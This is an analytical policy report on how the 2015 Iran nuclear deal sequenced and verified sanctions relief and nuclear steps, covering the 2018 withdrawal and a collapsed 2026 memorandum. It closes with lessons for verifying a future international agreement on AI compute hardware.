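Suppose the bank would earn a fee of €100,000 on the pumps and spend €60,000 on lawyers and checks, leaving a profit of €40,000. If a mistake about the owner could cost €1 billion, the deal is worth doing only if the chance of a mistake is below one in 25,000, which no investigator could promise. A small bank with hardly any American business might lose only €10 million, so it could accept a risk of up to one in 250.

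This matches what happened. The IMF counted 26 foreign banks with links to Iranian banks in 2015 and about 238 a year later, but they were small and medium-sized. Banks of that size could handle a shipment of pumps but could not easily finance a gas field or a fleet of airliners, which is a large part of why trade recovered sooner than investment.

Long loans also carried the risk that sanctions would return. The buyer of the pumps might pay within six months, but a factory loan could run for seven years, longer than a US president's term. In November 2016 Americans elected Donald Trump, who had attacked the deal throughout the campaign. A month later Congress extended the Iran Sanctions Act, one of the laws behind the secondary sanctions, by ten years. The extension reimposed no sanctions, but it reminded bankers that the law still existed.

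### Attempts to bring the banks back

The US government tried to reassure foreign banks. The Treasury issued long written guidance on the day relief began and added to it in October 2016. It confirmed that foreign banks could handle dollars for Iranian customers as long as the payment did not pass through an American bank. It also explained that companies in which a blacklisted person held a minority share were not automatically off limits. The guidance helped banks that wanted to take Iranian business and needed something to show their lawyers. But it did not allow Iranian payments to pass through New York, and a later administration could rewrite it.

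In May 2016 Secretary of State Kerry met European bankers in London and told them that they could do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, who had earlier run the Treasury's sanctions campaign against Iran, answered in the Wall Street Journal that his bank planned no new Iranian business. He found it strange that the US government was urging European banks to do business that it still forbade American banks to do.

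Even explicit permission did not guarantee relief. According to a 2018 Senate subcommittee report, the Treasury had secretly licensed the conversion of about $5.7 billion that Iran held in Omani currency. The money had to pass briefly through an American bank, and two American banks declined to take part. The licence removed the legal risk, but not the banks' concern for their reputations or the cost of checking the transaction.

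Licences worked better for aircraft. According to Gibson Dunn, the Treasury announced that it would look favourably on applications to sell airliners, and let companies negotiate and sign contracts that depended on getting a licence. Airbus needed licences too, because its jets contain many American parts. Companies could see in advance what permission they would need, and they signed orders within a year. But to pay for the aircraft, Iran still needed the same reluctant banks.

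### Whether the partners kept their promise

By the usual legal standard, the sanctioning governments kept their promises until May 2018. They lifted the sanctions they had listed, on the agreed day, and the annex had warned Iran about the embargo. On this reading, investors stayed away because of conditions in Iran that no promise about sanctions could have offset. Businesses there named access to finance as their biggest obstacle, followed by bureaucracy and unstable policy. Exporters needed 25 days to get goods out of the country. The IMF estimated that falling oil prices had also cost Iran about $166 billion since 2014, compared with $185 billion from sanctions.

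The opposing view is that relief is worth little if private firms will not use it. Iran had given up enriched uranium and a reactor core, which inspectors could weigh and photograph. In return, it received permission for others to trade with it. Iran's representative told the IMF board in March 2018 that the "dividend" from the deal had been "small and uncertain" so far. "Small" poorly describes an extra million barrels of oil a day, but it better describes the benefit to Iran given the money it could not bring home and the investment that never came.

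The number of foreign banks linked to Iran provides a rough test of the two views. It was 238 in 2016, about half the 2006 figure. Iran already had opaque companies and weak money-laundering controls in 2006, so these alone can't explain the drop. The main change since then was the American campaign against banks that dealt with Iran, although Iranian banks had also grown weaker and banks everywhere had become more careful about risky countries. The partners' remaining sanctions, and the memory of the old ones, probably caused much of the drop.

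It is also impossible to know whether the reluctance would have faded with time. Gibson Dunn notes that relief had been in force for less than a year when Trump won the election, but still thinks the reluctance would have lasted. The recovery had begun to spread beyond oil by 2017, though, so a few more quiet years might have brought in some of the larger banks.

The partners therefore kept their written promise, but Iran could fairly complain about how little it delivered in practice. The deal defined Iran's duties by results and the partners' duties mostly by legal acts. If Iran's duties had also been defined by legal acts, it could have met them by passing a law against surplus centrifuges, even if it removed none.

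### Proposals for measuring delivery

Iran could ask the Joint Commission's working group on the lifting of sanctions to discuss anything that seemed to be blocking its relief. But the group consisted of the same governments that Iran was complaining about. It had no inspectors and no agreed measure of success, and nothing in the deal depended on its finding that the benefits had arrived. The IMF came closest to being an independent judge, but it was reviewing Iran's economy for its own purposes, not to check the deal.

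A future agreement could give somebody that job. The hard part is choosing what to measure.

| Possible measure | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oil exports | Whether customers can buy | Iran may sell oil and be unable to use the money |
| Economic growth | Whether conditions are improving overall | Many causes besides sanctions, and large revisions |
| Usable reserves | How much foreign money Iran can spend | Iran can lower the figure by spending or committing it |
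| Number of foreign banks with Iranian links | Whether banks are willing to deal | A tiny bank counts as much as a giant |
| Test payments | Whether a particular legal payment goes through | Banks may treat a test better than ordinary business |

Economic growth would be the worst measure to use, because estimates of it can change a lot. In February 2017 the IMF expected Iran's economy to grow by 6.6% in 2016/17, but thirteen months later it put growth for the same year at 12.5%. A condition checked against the first figure might have been judged unmet, then found to have been met once the figure was revised.

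Usable reserves are a more promising measure because the IMF already estimates them. The Washington Institute noted that the IMF put Iran's at only $12.2 billion in 2021, after US sanctions had returned. The central bank's total reserves would have been a poor guide in 2017 too. They were enough to pay for almost 16 months of imports, but the IMF warned that Iran could not access all of them.

The US-Iranian memorandum of June 2026 set such a standard by requiring that Iran's released funds be "fully usable" for payment to anyone its central bank named. This is a better promise than lifting a sanction because an outside auditor could check whether payments reach their recipients by sending a few ordinary ones through different banks every month.

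But the United States had promised something it could not deliver alone. Most of the money, roughly $100 billion by Gibson Dunn's account, was in restricted accounts in other countries. Washington could stop threatening the banks that held it, but the banks would still decide whether to release it. Many also followed EU and British sanctions, which the memorandum did not cover. Victims of terrorism, who had won court judgments against Iran worth tens of billions of dollars, could try to claim the smaller sums held in the United States. The memorandum named no one to check the result, and it collapsed within weeks, so nobody learned whether the standard would have worked.

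The Quincy Institute's plan, published in 2025, would license up to $25 billion a year of American exports to Iran, so that companies and workers in both countries would want the deal to last. A joint economic commission would agree on triggers for "snap-forward", meaning extra trade or the release of more assets when Iran behaved well. The plan would address one defect of the 2015 deal, which gave American business almost no stake in it.

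But the plan doesn't fully check that relief arrived. Its triggers would still depend mostly on what Iran had done, and the commission would have no stated duty to certify that earlier benefits had arrived. The export licences would also last only a year, renewable if both governments certified compliance. That would protect American leverage but repeat the problem that kept lenders away, because banks are unlikely to finance a ten-year aircraft order on a one-year licence. The plan's five-year permission for foreign subsidiaries of American companies would be more useful to investors.

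Any such scheme also has to specify what happens if the benefits fall short. If Iran could drop its nuclear limits whenever investment was low, it would suffer less from its own corruption and bad banks, and its partners would be answerable for private companies' decisions. It would be more workable to hold governments to what they control, such as deciding licence applications within a fixed number of days and keeping at least one large bank available for legal payments. If test payments still failed, the partners could owe a substitute that does not depend on anyone's willingness to take risks. The interim agreement had already used such a benefit: scheduled cash instalments, which both sides could count.

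## Guarding against reversal after the first exchange

Both sides had carried out their parts of the first exchange by the evening of 16 January 2016, but either could still reverse its steps. Iran had centrifuges in storage, and the United States had waived its sanctions laws without repealing them. From then on, the safety of the exchange depended on how long each reversal would take and what the other side could do in the meantime.

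### How fast each side could undo its moves

| Move | How to reverse it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Iran stored about 13,000 surplus centrifuges | Reinstall them | About three months for the advanced IR-2ms (Albright's estimate), two to three years for all of them (Moniz's) |
| Iran sent its enriched uranium abroad | Enrich more | Nearly seven years at the permitted output, less with extra machines |
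| Iran filled the Arak core with concrete | Make or buy another vessel | Iran had not started a reactor there by June 2025, when Israel bombed the site |
| Iran applied the Additional Protocol | Stop applying it | Immediate, in February 2021 |
| The United States waived its sanctions | Withdraw the waivers or let them lapse | One decision, then up to 180 days for companies to wind down, in 2018 |
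| The Security Council ended its sanctions | One party to the deal gives notice | 30 days, in 2025 |
| Iran spent money it had received | None | Never |

Iran gave up about 8,000 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. By a rough calculation, Iran would have needed about 80 months to replace that amount at Albright's estimate of 100 kilograms a month.

Iran's partners could take back what they had given, except for the cash, faster than Iran could rebuild its nuclear programme. Several of the US sanctions waivers lapsed after 120 or 180 days unless the administration renewed them, so a president could restore those sanctions by doing nothing. Iran's quickest reversal was to restrict inspections, which would have alarmed its partners but would not by itself have brought Iran closer to a bomb.

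### The American withdrawal and Iran's reply

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within its nuclear limits. *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the withdrawal as coming "despite Iran's compliance". Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, including the expiry dates on its limits and its lack of any limit on missiles. Good inspection reports could protect Iran against a false accusation of cheating, but they could not stop a partner from leaving because it disliked the terms.

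The United States reimposed sanctions in two stages, in August and November 2018, with those on oil and banking in the second. It let eight buyers keep importing some Iranian oil until May 2019. Iran had been exporting about 2.5 million barrels of crude a day before the US withdrawal, and by late 2019 most estimates were below half a million.

The EU forbade its companies to comply with the American sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany set up a payment company to handle trade with Iran. Its first transaction, for medical goods, was completed in March 2020, nearly two years after the withdrawal. European governments had struggled to persuade banks to do business with Iran even when US law allowed it, so they had little chance after the sanctions returned.

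Iran kept to its limits for a year. In May 2019 it began to drop them, at first in steps about 60 days apart, and said it would reverse each step if sanctions relief returned.

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile and enriched to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
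| January 2020 | Declared that it would observe no limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20% |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% |
| June 2022 | Removed IAEA cameras |

Iran used the steps of 2019 to bargain. It could have diluted a few hundred kilograms of uranium within weeks, and it raised the pressure gradually to give the Europeans time to offer something. The steps of 2021 were much more dangerous. In the earlier illustration that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, going from 60% to 90% requires removing only about four more atoms of uranium-238.

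Sanctions and attacks inside Iran both contributed to the change. Iran's parliament ordered the 20% enrichment and the cut in inspections in December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran began enriching to 60% after sabotage at Natanz the following April. But the American withdrawal had already removed most of what Iran stood to lose by responding this way.

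Two of the losses were permanent. Iran learned to run advanced centrifuges in large numbers, and in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, Davenport (2026) calls the knowledge it has gained since the withdrawal "irreversible", because Iran could use it to rebuild quickly even after dismantling every plant. The IAEA also lost part of its record of what workshops made while inspectors were away. Inspectors can return to a workshop in a day, but that doesn't recover the missing record. For a time, Iran left some cameras running but kept the recordings.

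In February 2021 Iran also stopped observing a rule requiring it to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule, which Iran preferred, let it wait to report a facility until six months before bringing in nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks*, the IAEA says a state cannot suspend the newer rule on its own.

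The steps Iran had completed by January 2016 continued to protect the other parties for a while after sanctions relief ended. When Iran began breaching the deal, it had far less uranium and far fewer centrifuges than in 2015. By 2022, though, US officials estimated its breakout time at a few weeks. Renewed pressure did not produce the stricter deal Trump had expected.

### Why the talks of 2021 and 2022 failed

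President Joe Biden wanted to rejoin the deal and Iran wanted the sanctions lifted, so both could in principle have returned to their 2016 positions, but they immediately disagreed about who should go first. Khamenei said in February 2021 that Iran would return to its limits only after Washington had lifted its sanctions in practice and Iran had verified this. Biden said he would not lift sanctions to get Iran back to the table.

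The United States and Iran negotiated indirectly in Vienna from April 2021, with European diplomats carrying messages between them. The delegations soon needed a separate group of experts to work out the order of steps. The list of sanctions was harder to agree than in 2015 because the Trump administration had put some of the same banks and companies under terrorism sanctions, which the deal did not cover. Iran saw these as relabelled nuclear sanctions, while American officials thought at least some were justified.

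Iran also wanted a guarantee that the next president would not withdraw from the deal again. Biden could not give one. A treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, which he had no prospect of getting, and even a treaty might not have prevented another withdrawal. Iran instead sought to store its advanced centrifuges rather than destroy them, so that it could respond quickly if the United States withdrew again. But storing them would have made a restored deal less valuable to Washington.

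By March 2022 the negotiators had a nearly complete text. Iran then pressed the United States to remove the Revolutionary Guards from its list of terrorist organisations, and Russia held up the talks with demands about its own trade with Iran. In August, as it had in 2015, Iran demanded that the IAEA close its inquiry into undeclared sites before the deal took effect. The Europeans refused to interfere with the inquiry, and the talks stalled in September.

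No single demand explains the failure. In 2015 Iran could still hope that an American commitment would outlast the president who made it. By 2021 it had seen the next president withdraw from the deal, so its estimate of p in the earlier model had fallen, and a promise about the order of steps could do little to raise it.

### What snapback could reverse in 2025

After the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to revive the deal, Britain, France and Germany used snapback to restore the UN sanctions. Russia and China opposed this and deny that the sanctions were restored. The three governments could not have restored Iran's oil sales in the same way, because the United States controlled the sanctions that mattered most to buyers. Iran had no procedure for getting its benefits back if a partner left. Its only remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments, and it had already stopped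 meeting most of them.

Snapback could not undo Iran's nuclear advances either. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and the returning sanctions did not remove any of it. The sanctions also became an obstacle to the next agreement, because lifting them again would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported doubts in June 2026 about whether a divided Security Council could deliver the relief Iran was asking for.

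### The memorandum of June 2026

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad memorandum on 17 June 2026 to end the war that had begun in February. The memorandum reversed the 2015 deal's order. The United States would immediately let Iran sell oil and end its naval blockade, and the two governments would negotiate Iran's nuclear obligations over the next 60 days.

NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) has 14 paragraphs. Paragraphs 7 to 13 matter most for the order of steps.

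| Paragraph | Promise | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The United States will end all sanctions on Iran, including the UN's | On a schedule to be negotiated for the final deal |
| 8 | Iran reaffirms that it will not seek nuclear weapons. The two sides will settle what happens to its enriched uranium, at minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision, and discuss enrichment | The pledge at once, the rest in the final deal |
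| 9 | Iran keeps its nuclear programme as it is. The United States adds no sanctions and sends no more forces to the region | From signature to the final deal |
| 10 | The US Treasury waives sanctions on Iranian oil exports and related banking, insurance and transport | Immediately |
| 11 | The United States makes Iran's frozen funds fully usable | When the memorandum takes effect, by procedures still to be negotiated |
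| 12 | The two sides set up a body to monitor performance | No date |
| 13 | Talks on the remaining paragraphs start once the ceasefire, shipping, oil and frozen-funds measures have begun, and depend on those measures continuing | Before the nuclear talks |

Paragraph 13 reverses the 2015 order. The United States had to begin sanctions relief and keep it going for nuclear talks to take place, and Iran could receive that relief without first taking a nuclear step.

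Under paragraph 5, Iran immediately had to arrange safe passage for commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet from the Persian Gulf. Iran had closed the strait during the war. In the early exchange, Iran therefore made a concession on shipping in return for concessions on shipping and oil, and the nuclear programme was left for later. *The U.S.-Iran MoU* (Lincy and Caves, 2026) called the result lopsided and pointed out that if the talks failed, the memorandum would have done nothing about Iran's enriched uranium, whereas under the 2013 agreement Iran had begun diluting its most dangerous material straight away.

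The nuclear freeze in paragraph 9 was also weak because nobody could check it at the sites that mattered, where Iran had refused to admit inspectors since the bombing of June 2025. And Washington could not keep some of the promises in paragraph 7 on its own, because they required repealing Security Council and IAEA resolutions.

The Treasury issued the oil licence within days, and it ran to 21 August. It was more generous than the 2016 relief in allowing payment in dollars, even for cargoes on some blacklisted ships (Steptoe, 2026). The Treasury said Iran had committed to IAEA inspections (Geo News, *US authorises Iranian oil sales amid talks on final peace deal*, 2026), but the only such commitment in the memorandum is to supervision of the dilution. The next day Iran said that inspectors could not visit the bombed sites (Al-Monitor, *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear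 sites*, 2026).

The two sides also disagreed about the frozen funds. American officials tied their release to future Iranian commitments, while Iran said some had already been released, according to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Paragraph 11 supports either reading, because it promises the funds on implementation but leaves the procedures to the talks.

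### The collapse

Fighting resumed within two weeks of the signing. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back (Davenport, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. On 7 July projectiles hit three tankers, and Washington revoked the oil licence hours later. A US official told reporters that Iran's actions in the strait were unacceptable and needed consequences (AP, *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil*, 2026).

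The licence had lasted 16 days. Under OFAC's *General License X1* (2026), companies had until 17 July to finish existing business, whereas in 2018 they had months. They could not load new cargoes, and they had to put any payment owed to a blacklisted Iranian party into a blocked account in the United States.

American strikes on 8 and 9 July led to Iranian attacks on US bases in four countries, according to Costello's *Killing the U.S.-Iran MOU Risks Ensuring a Forever War With Iran*, which criticizes the strikes. The US military had stopped enforcing the blockade on 18 June. On 13 July it announced that it would resume enforcement the next day, as Attal (2026) reported in *U.S. forces to reimpose naval blockade on Iranian ports starting Tuesday*. When the 60 days ran out on 17 August, the two governments were further apart than in June, according to ABC7 Chicago's *60-day deadline for an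 Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026).

Neither side had moved much by late 2026. Vice President JD Vance sent a letter proposing direct talks, which Iran's foreign minister called positive, but the minister saw no need for a meeting. On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal because "we've got their money" and their strait, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The next day the IAEA described regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran is thought to keep its most highly enriched uranium. The agency also asked for design information on an enrichment plant in the same complex. Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on the day Israel attacked in June 2025.

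*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's ambassador told the agency's board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The United States and three European governments replied in November that, according to the IAEA director general, there was no technical reason preventing access.

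### The effect of the order and the effect of the war

The memorandum broke down over ships and air strikes, not because Iran took relief and then broke a nuclear promise, so its collapse does not show that giving relief first fails. *Not Quite the End*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, describes the document as primarily a way to stop a war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz. An agreement that put the nuclear steps first would have met the same quarrel over the strait. It might never have started, because Iran would have had to dig up its uranium while Trump was threatening to bomb the country again.

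The order mattered more for what was left after the collapse. Iran still had all its enriched uranium, and inspectors knew no more about it than they had in June. But if the 2013 freeze had collapsed after two months, Iran's partners would still have benefited from the dilution of some of its uranium gas enriched to 20%.

Paragraph 13 also meant that the dispute over tanker shipping caused the uranium negotiations to collapse. Once Washington had revoked the oil licence and resumed the blockade, two of the conditions for nuclear talks were no longer met.

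Giving Iran relief first did less harm than critics had feared, because the United States could take back nearly all of it. Lincy and Caves expected the memorandum to bring Iran an economic windfall, and thought restoring the blockade would take considerable political will. Washington restored it after 26 days, and Trump's remark in November suggests that most of the frozen money never moved. Giving relief first carries little risk if it can be cancelled quickly, but the receiver then has little reason to make permanent concessions in return.

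A small nuclear condition might have been possible even in wartime. Before the memorandum, the Arms Control Association suggested agreeing on dates for Iran to report where its enriched uranium was and for inspections to resume, and making some of the relief or frozen funds depend on meeting those dates. A report would not have required anyone to enter a damaged tunnel. Iran might still have refused, since a list of locations could help an enemy choose targets.

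### Protections that might have helped

Legislative approval is the most obvious protection against a president who changes course, but it was not available in 2015, when majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the deal. It might also have protected Iran less than it seems, because American presidents have left several ratified treaties without asking the Senate. Repealing the sanctions statutes would have protected Iran better than a ratified treaty, though a later president could have rebuilt many of the sanctions under emergency powers. Legislatures can also force a reversal, as Iran's did in December 2020.

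In 2026, a vote in Congress could have changed the order of the steps. Under a 2015 law, the president generally has to submit nuclear agreements with Iran to Congress, and some sanctions relief may have to wait during the review. Steptoe found it unclear whether the administration thought the law covered the memorandum. If Congress had reviewed the memorandum first, the ships might have come under attack before any oil licence existed.

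Destroying Iran's stored centrifuges in stages would have helped its partners more than keeping them all in storage. Suppose Iran had destroyed 200 of its roughly 1,200 stored IR-2ms after every six months of uninterrupted sanctions relief. By May 2018 it would have destroyed 800. The remaining 400 could have raised its output to about 6,700 separative work units a year, instead of the 9,900 possible with all 1,200, so enriching enough uranium for one bomb would have taken about nine months rather than six. Iran would have lost machines only while it was receiving relief, which is fairer than destroying them all at the start. But the scheme would not have stopped Trump from leaving the deal, and Iran could still have built newer models, as it did.

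In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it under agreed rules. Iran's enriched uranium could have gone to a neutral store that would return it if sanctions came back without an IAEA finding against Iran. The threat of return would have given the United States more reason to stay in the deal in 2018. But the custodian would have had to hand over several bombs' worth of partly enriched uranium during a crisis, and few governments would honour that promise.

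Escrow is better suited to money. In June 2026 the two sides could have placed part of the frozen funds with a bank that neither controlled, which would have paid them out in instalments as the IAEA confirmed each report or visit. Iran would then have had a reason to let inspectors in, and the United States could not have responded to an attack on a tanker by cancelling an instalment Iran had already earned. The blocked accounts in the July licence offered no such protection, because one of the parties controlled them. A neutral bank would still have needed a binding assurance that the United States would not sanction it for paying.

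A deposit to compensate Iran for a US withdrawal would be unlikely to cover much of its loss. If the return of sanctions cost Iran $50 billion a year (an invented figure, but plausible given its oil earnings), a $5 billion deposit would cover about five weeks. Congress would have been unlikely to approve even that. A cheaper form of compensation would give companies several years, instead of 10 or 180 days, to finish contracts they had signed while relief was in force. Trump could still have left in 2018, but Iran would have kept some of its trade for longer, and banks would have had less reason to refuse long loans in 2016. This grace period would have needed the force of law, because otherwise a president could have revoked it along with the waivers.

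## Choosing and checking first steps in an AI compute agreement

No agreement on AI compute exists yet. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Two months later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither promise limits anyone's chips, so for now the Iran method can only be compared with published proposals.

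Some writers on AI agreements have studied the Iran deal. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the deal's inspectors mostly applied standard IAEA methods more often or at more kinds of site. The one new mechanism was a channel through which Iran had to get approval for nuclear-related imports. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, used Iran as a case study of non-compliance and noted critics' fears that Iran could still do nuclear work in secret. Both works draw lessons about verification and institutions rather than about who should move first. The pairing of Iranian steps with compute steps below, the views on which steps would make good gates, and the worked calculations are this report's own inferences.

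*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the fullest draft agreement. It would ban training runs (the computations that produce AI models) of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. A more modest agreement would still need many of the same first steps.

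### Counterparts to Iran's first steps

The table compares possible first steps on compute by speed, visibility and effect on risk, the tests that Iran's best steps met. The speeds are rough judgements, since nobody has tried these steps under a treaty.

| Iran's step | Compute counterpart | Speed | Visibility | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared its centrifuge parts | Declare AI chips by serial number, owner and site | Months for large owners | High for the chips on the list | Small by itself, but later checks depend on it |
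| Put surplus centrifuges in a monitored hall | Bring chips into monitored data centres | Months for large sites, longer for scattered chips | High | Moderate |
| Disconnected and stored centrifuges | Power down excess chips and store them | Weeks | High | Large, but easy to reverse |
| Shipped out uranium and filled the Arak core with concrete | Destroy chips | Months | High | Large and lasting |
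| Opened rotor production to monitoring | Monitor chip factories | Months to begin | High at known factories | Small at first, then growing |
| Accepted the Additional Protocol | Accept short-notice visits to undeclared sites | One letter | Low until inspectors ask for a visit | Depends on use |

Declaring chips would be quick because large owners presumably keep inventories already. But declaring them wouldn't restrict anyone, so it would be a weak reason to release a large benefit.

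Scher and colleagues would go further and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could keep their chips in place, since inspectors could come to them. Collecting small clusters from universities and start-ups would take much longer. A first step could cover only the large sites and leave the small clusters for later, much as the other parties to the Iran deal let Iran remove the cables from Fordow after sanctions relief had begun.

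Powering down chips is the closest match to storing centrifuges. Inspectors could confirm it with a power meter, seals and cameras. But a data centre could probably restart its chips in days, whereas Iran would have needed about three months to reinstall its best centrifuges. The parties could lengthen the restart time by removing the high-speed network equipment that lets thousands of chips work as one machine and storing it elsewhere, much as Iran removed the pipework at Natanz. Leaving the chips idle would be expensive for the owner, since 100,000 H100s, worth about $3 billion at the 2025 price, would lose value as newer chips came out.

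Destroying chips would be harder to undo. Baker describes inspections in which officials watch chips being destroyed, for example by melting. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips intact might make breakout too fast, and that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the chips and their supply chain were gone. Their proposal still keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI systems.

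Monitoring production looks like the strongest candidate for a first step. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). So inspectors could begin at a few sites. As with Iran's rotors, monitoring would control new production without revealing existing stocks. It would also work less well as China builds up its own chip industry.

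A sensible first set of required steps might be declaring large data centres, inspecting a sample of the declared chips, monitoring the main chip factories, and powering down an agreed set of chips under seal. Inspectors could confirm each step by looking at hardware, without judging what anyone had computed.

### Which verification methods are ready

Several recent papers rate verification methods by readiness. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for methods that the US export-control agency could introduce within about a year. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms from deployable to speculative and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. The table draws mainly on these two papers.

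| Method | What inspectors could learn | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether listed chips are present and working | Usable now | Takes a lot of labour |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is running at large scale | Usable now for rough checks | Cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip, and where | Near-term | Omits chips that nobody reported |
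| Location check by signal delay | Whether a running chip is roughly where its owner says | Near-term, with a basic prototype | Does not work on chips that are switched off |
| Metering built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread | No working prototypes |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Whether anyone has opened the hardware | Several years for high security | Early versions may be less secure |

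A 2026 US indictment shows how an owner might defeat an on-site inspection. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and set out non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the ones they had shipped. One of the men allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that equipment works and look for altered labels. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using the secret cryptographic key stored inside it.

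The location check uses the same key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could also fake a chip's location by using unusually fast private lines or taking over one of the servers. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

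This method would not work for chips in storage, because a chip that is switched off cannot reply. If an agreement required excess chips to be powered down, inspectors would need to monitor them with seals, cameras and visits, as they did with Iran's stored centrifuges.

Checking what chips are doing is harder than finding them. Software has recognised AI training from power and network measurements with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator was cooperating. Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording network traffic at the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator had used the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also consider devices that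 intercept data passing between chips. They expect that operators will be able to get around both these devices and the security features inside chips until researchers make substantial progress.

Ansari argues that hardware only needs to show evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than be impossible to break into. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but defeating it on thousands would be impractical. A state poses a greater danger if it introduces a hidden flaw at the factory, because the flaw would affect every chip in a production run.

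Harack, Trager and colleagues make a similar overall judgement in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust. This is a reason to base the first gate on where chips are and whether they are switched on. A limit on what the chips compute could follow once the tools exist.

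### Checking a sample of declared chips

Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. Suppose a country declares one million chips, and 1% of them are missing or altered. If inspectors pick chips at random, each pick has a 99% chance of being sound. The chance of finding at least one bad chip among 300 is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The result depends heavily on the share of chips that are missing but barely on the total, so 300 checks would do almost as well for ten million chips. In a stock of one million, 1% is 10,000 chips, enough for a serious secret project. If only 1,000 were missing, 300 checks would reveal at least one missing chip just 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

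The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a bad chip when they see one. If replicas fooled them half the time, the chance of detection with 300 checks would fall to 78%, and the inspectors would need about 600 checks to restore it. The inspectors must choose the serial numbers themselves, at short notice, so that the owner can't move good chips to wherever the inspectors are going. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors could instead ask for particular chips to be sent to them within 24 to 48 hours.

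A missing chip would not prove cheating, because it might have been replaced after a fault. In one study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, operators would replace about 4,500 chips a year in a stock of one million, so the registry would have to record replacements promptly.

As with Iran's rotor tubes, even a perfect result would confirm only what the country had declared. If it declared 1 million chips but owned 1.1 million, inspectors would learn nothing about the other 100,000.

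### Looking for undeclared chips

Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would provide enough assurance, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors have to both account for all the computing at known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones.

Chip production and sales records offer a check that inspectors lacked in Iran, which did not have to report its past imports of centrifuge materials. If chip makers and distributors opened their sales records, inspectors could compare the number of chips sold into a country with the number it declared, though smuggling makes sales records less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them.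 They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

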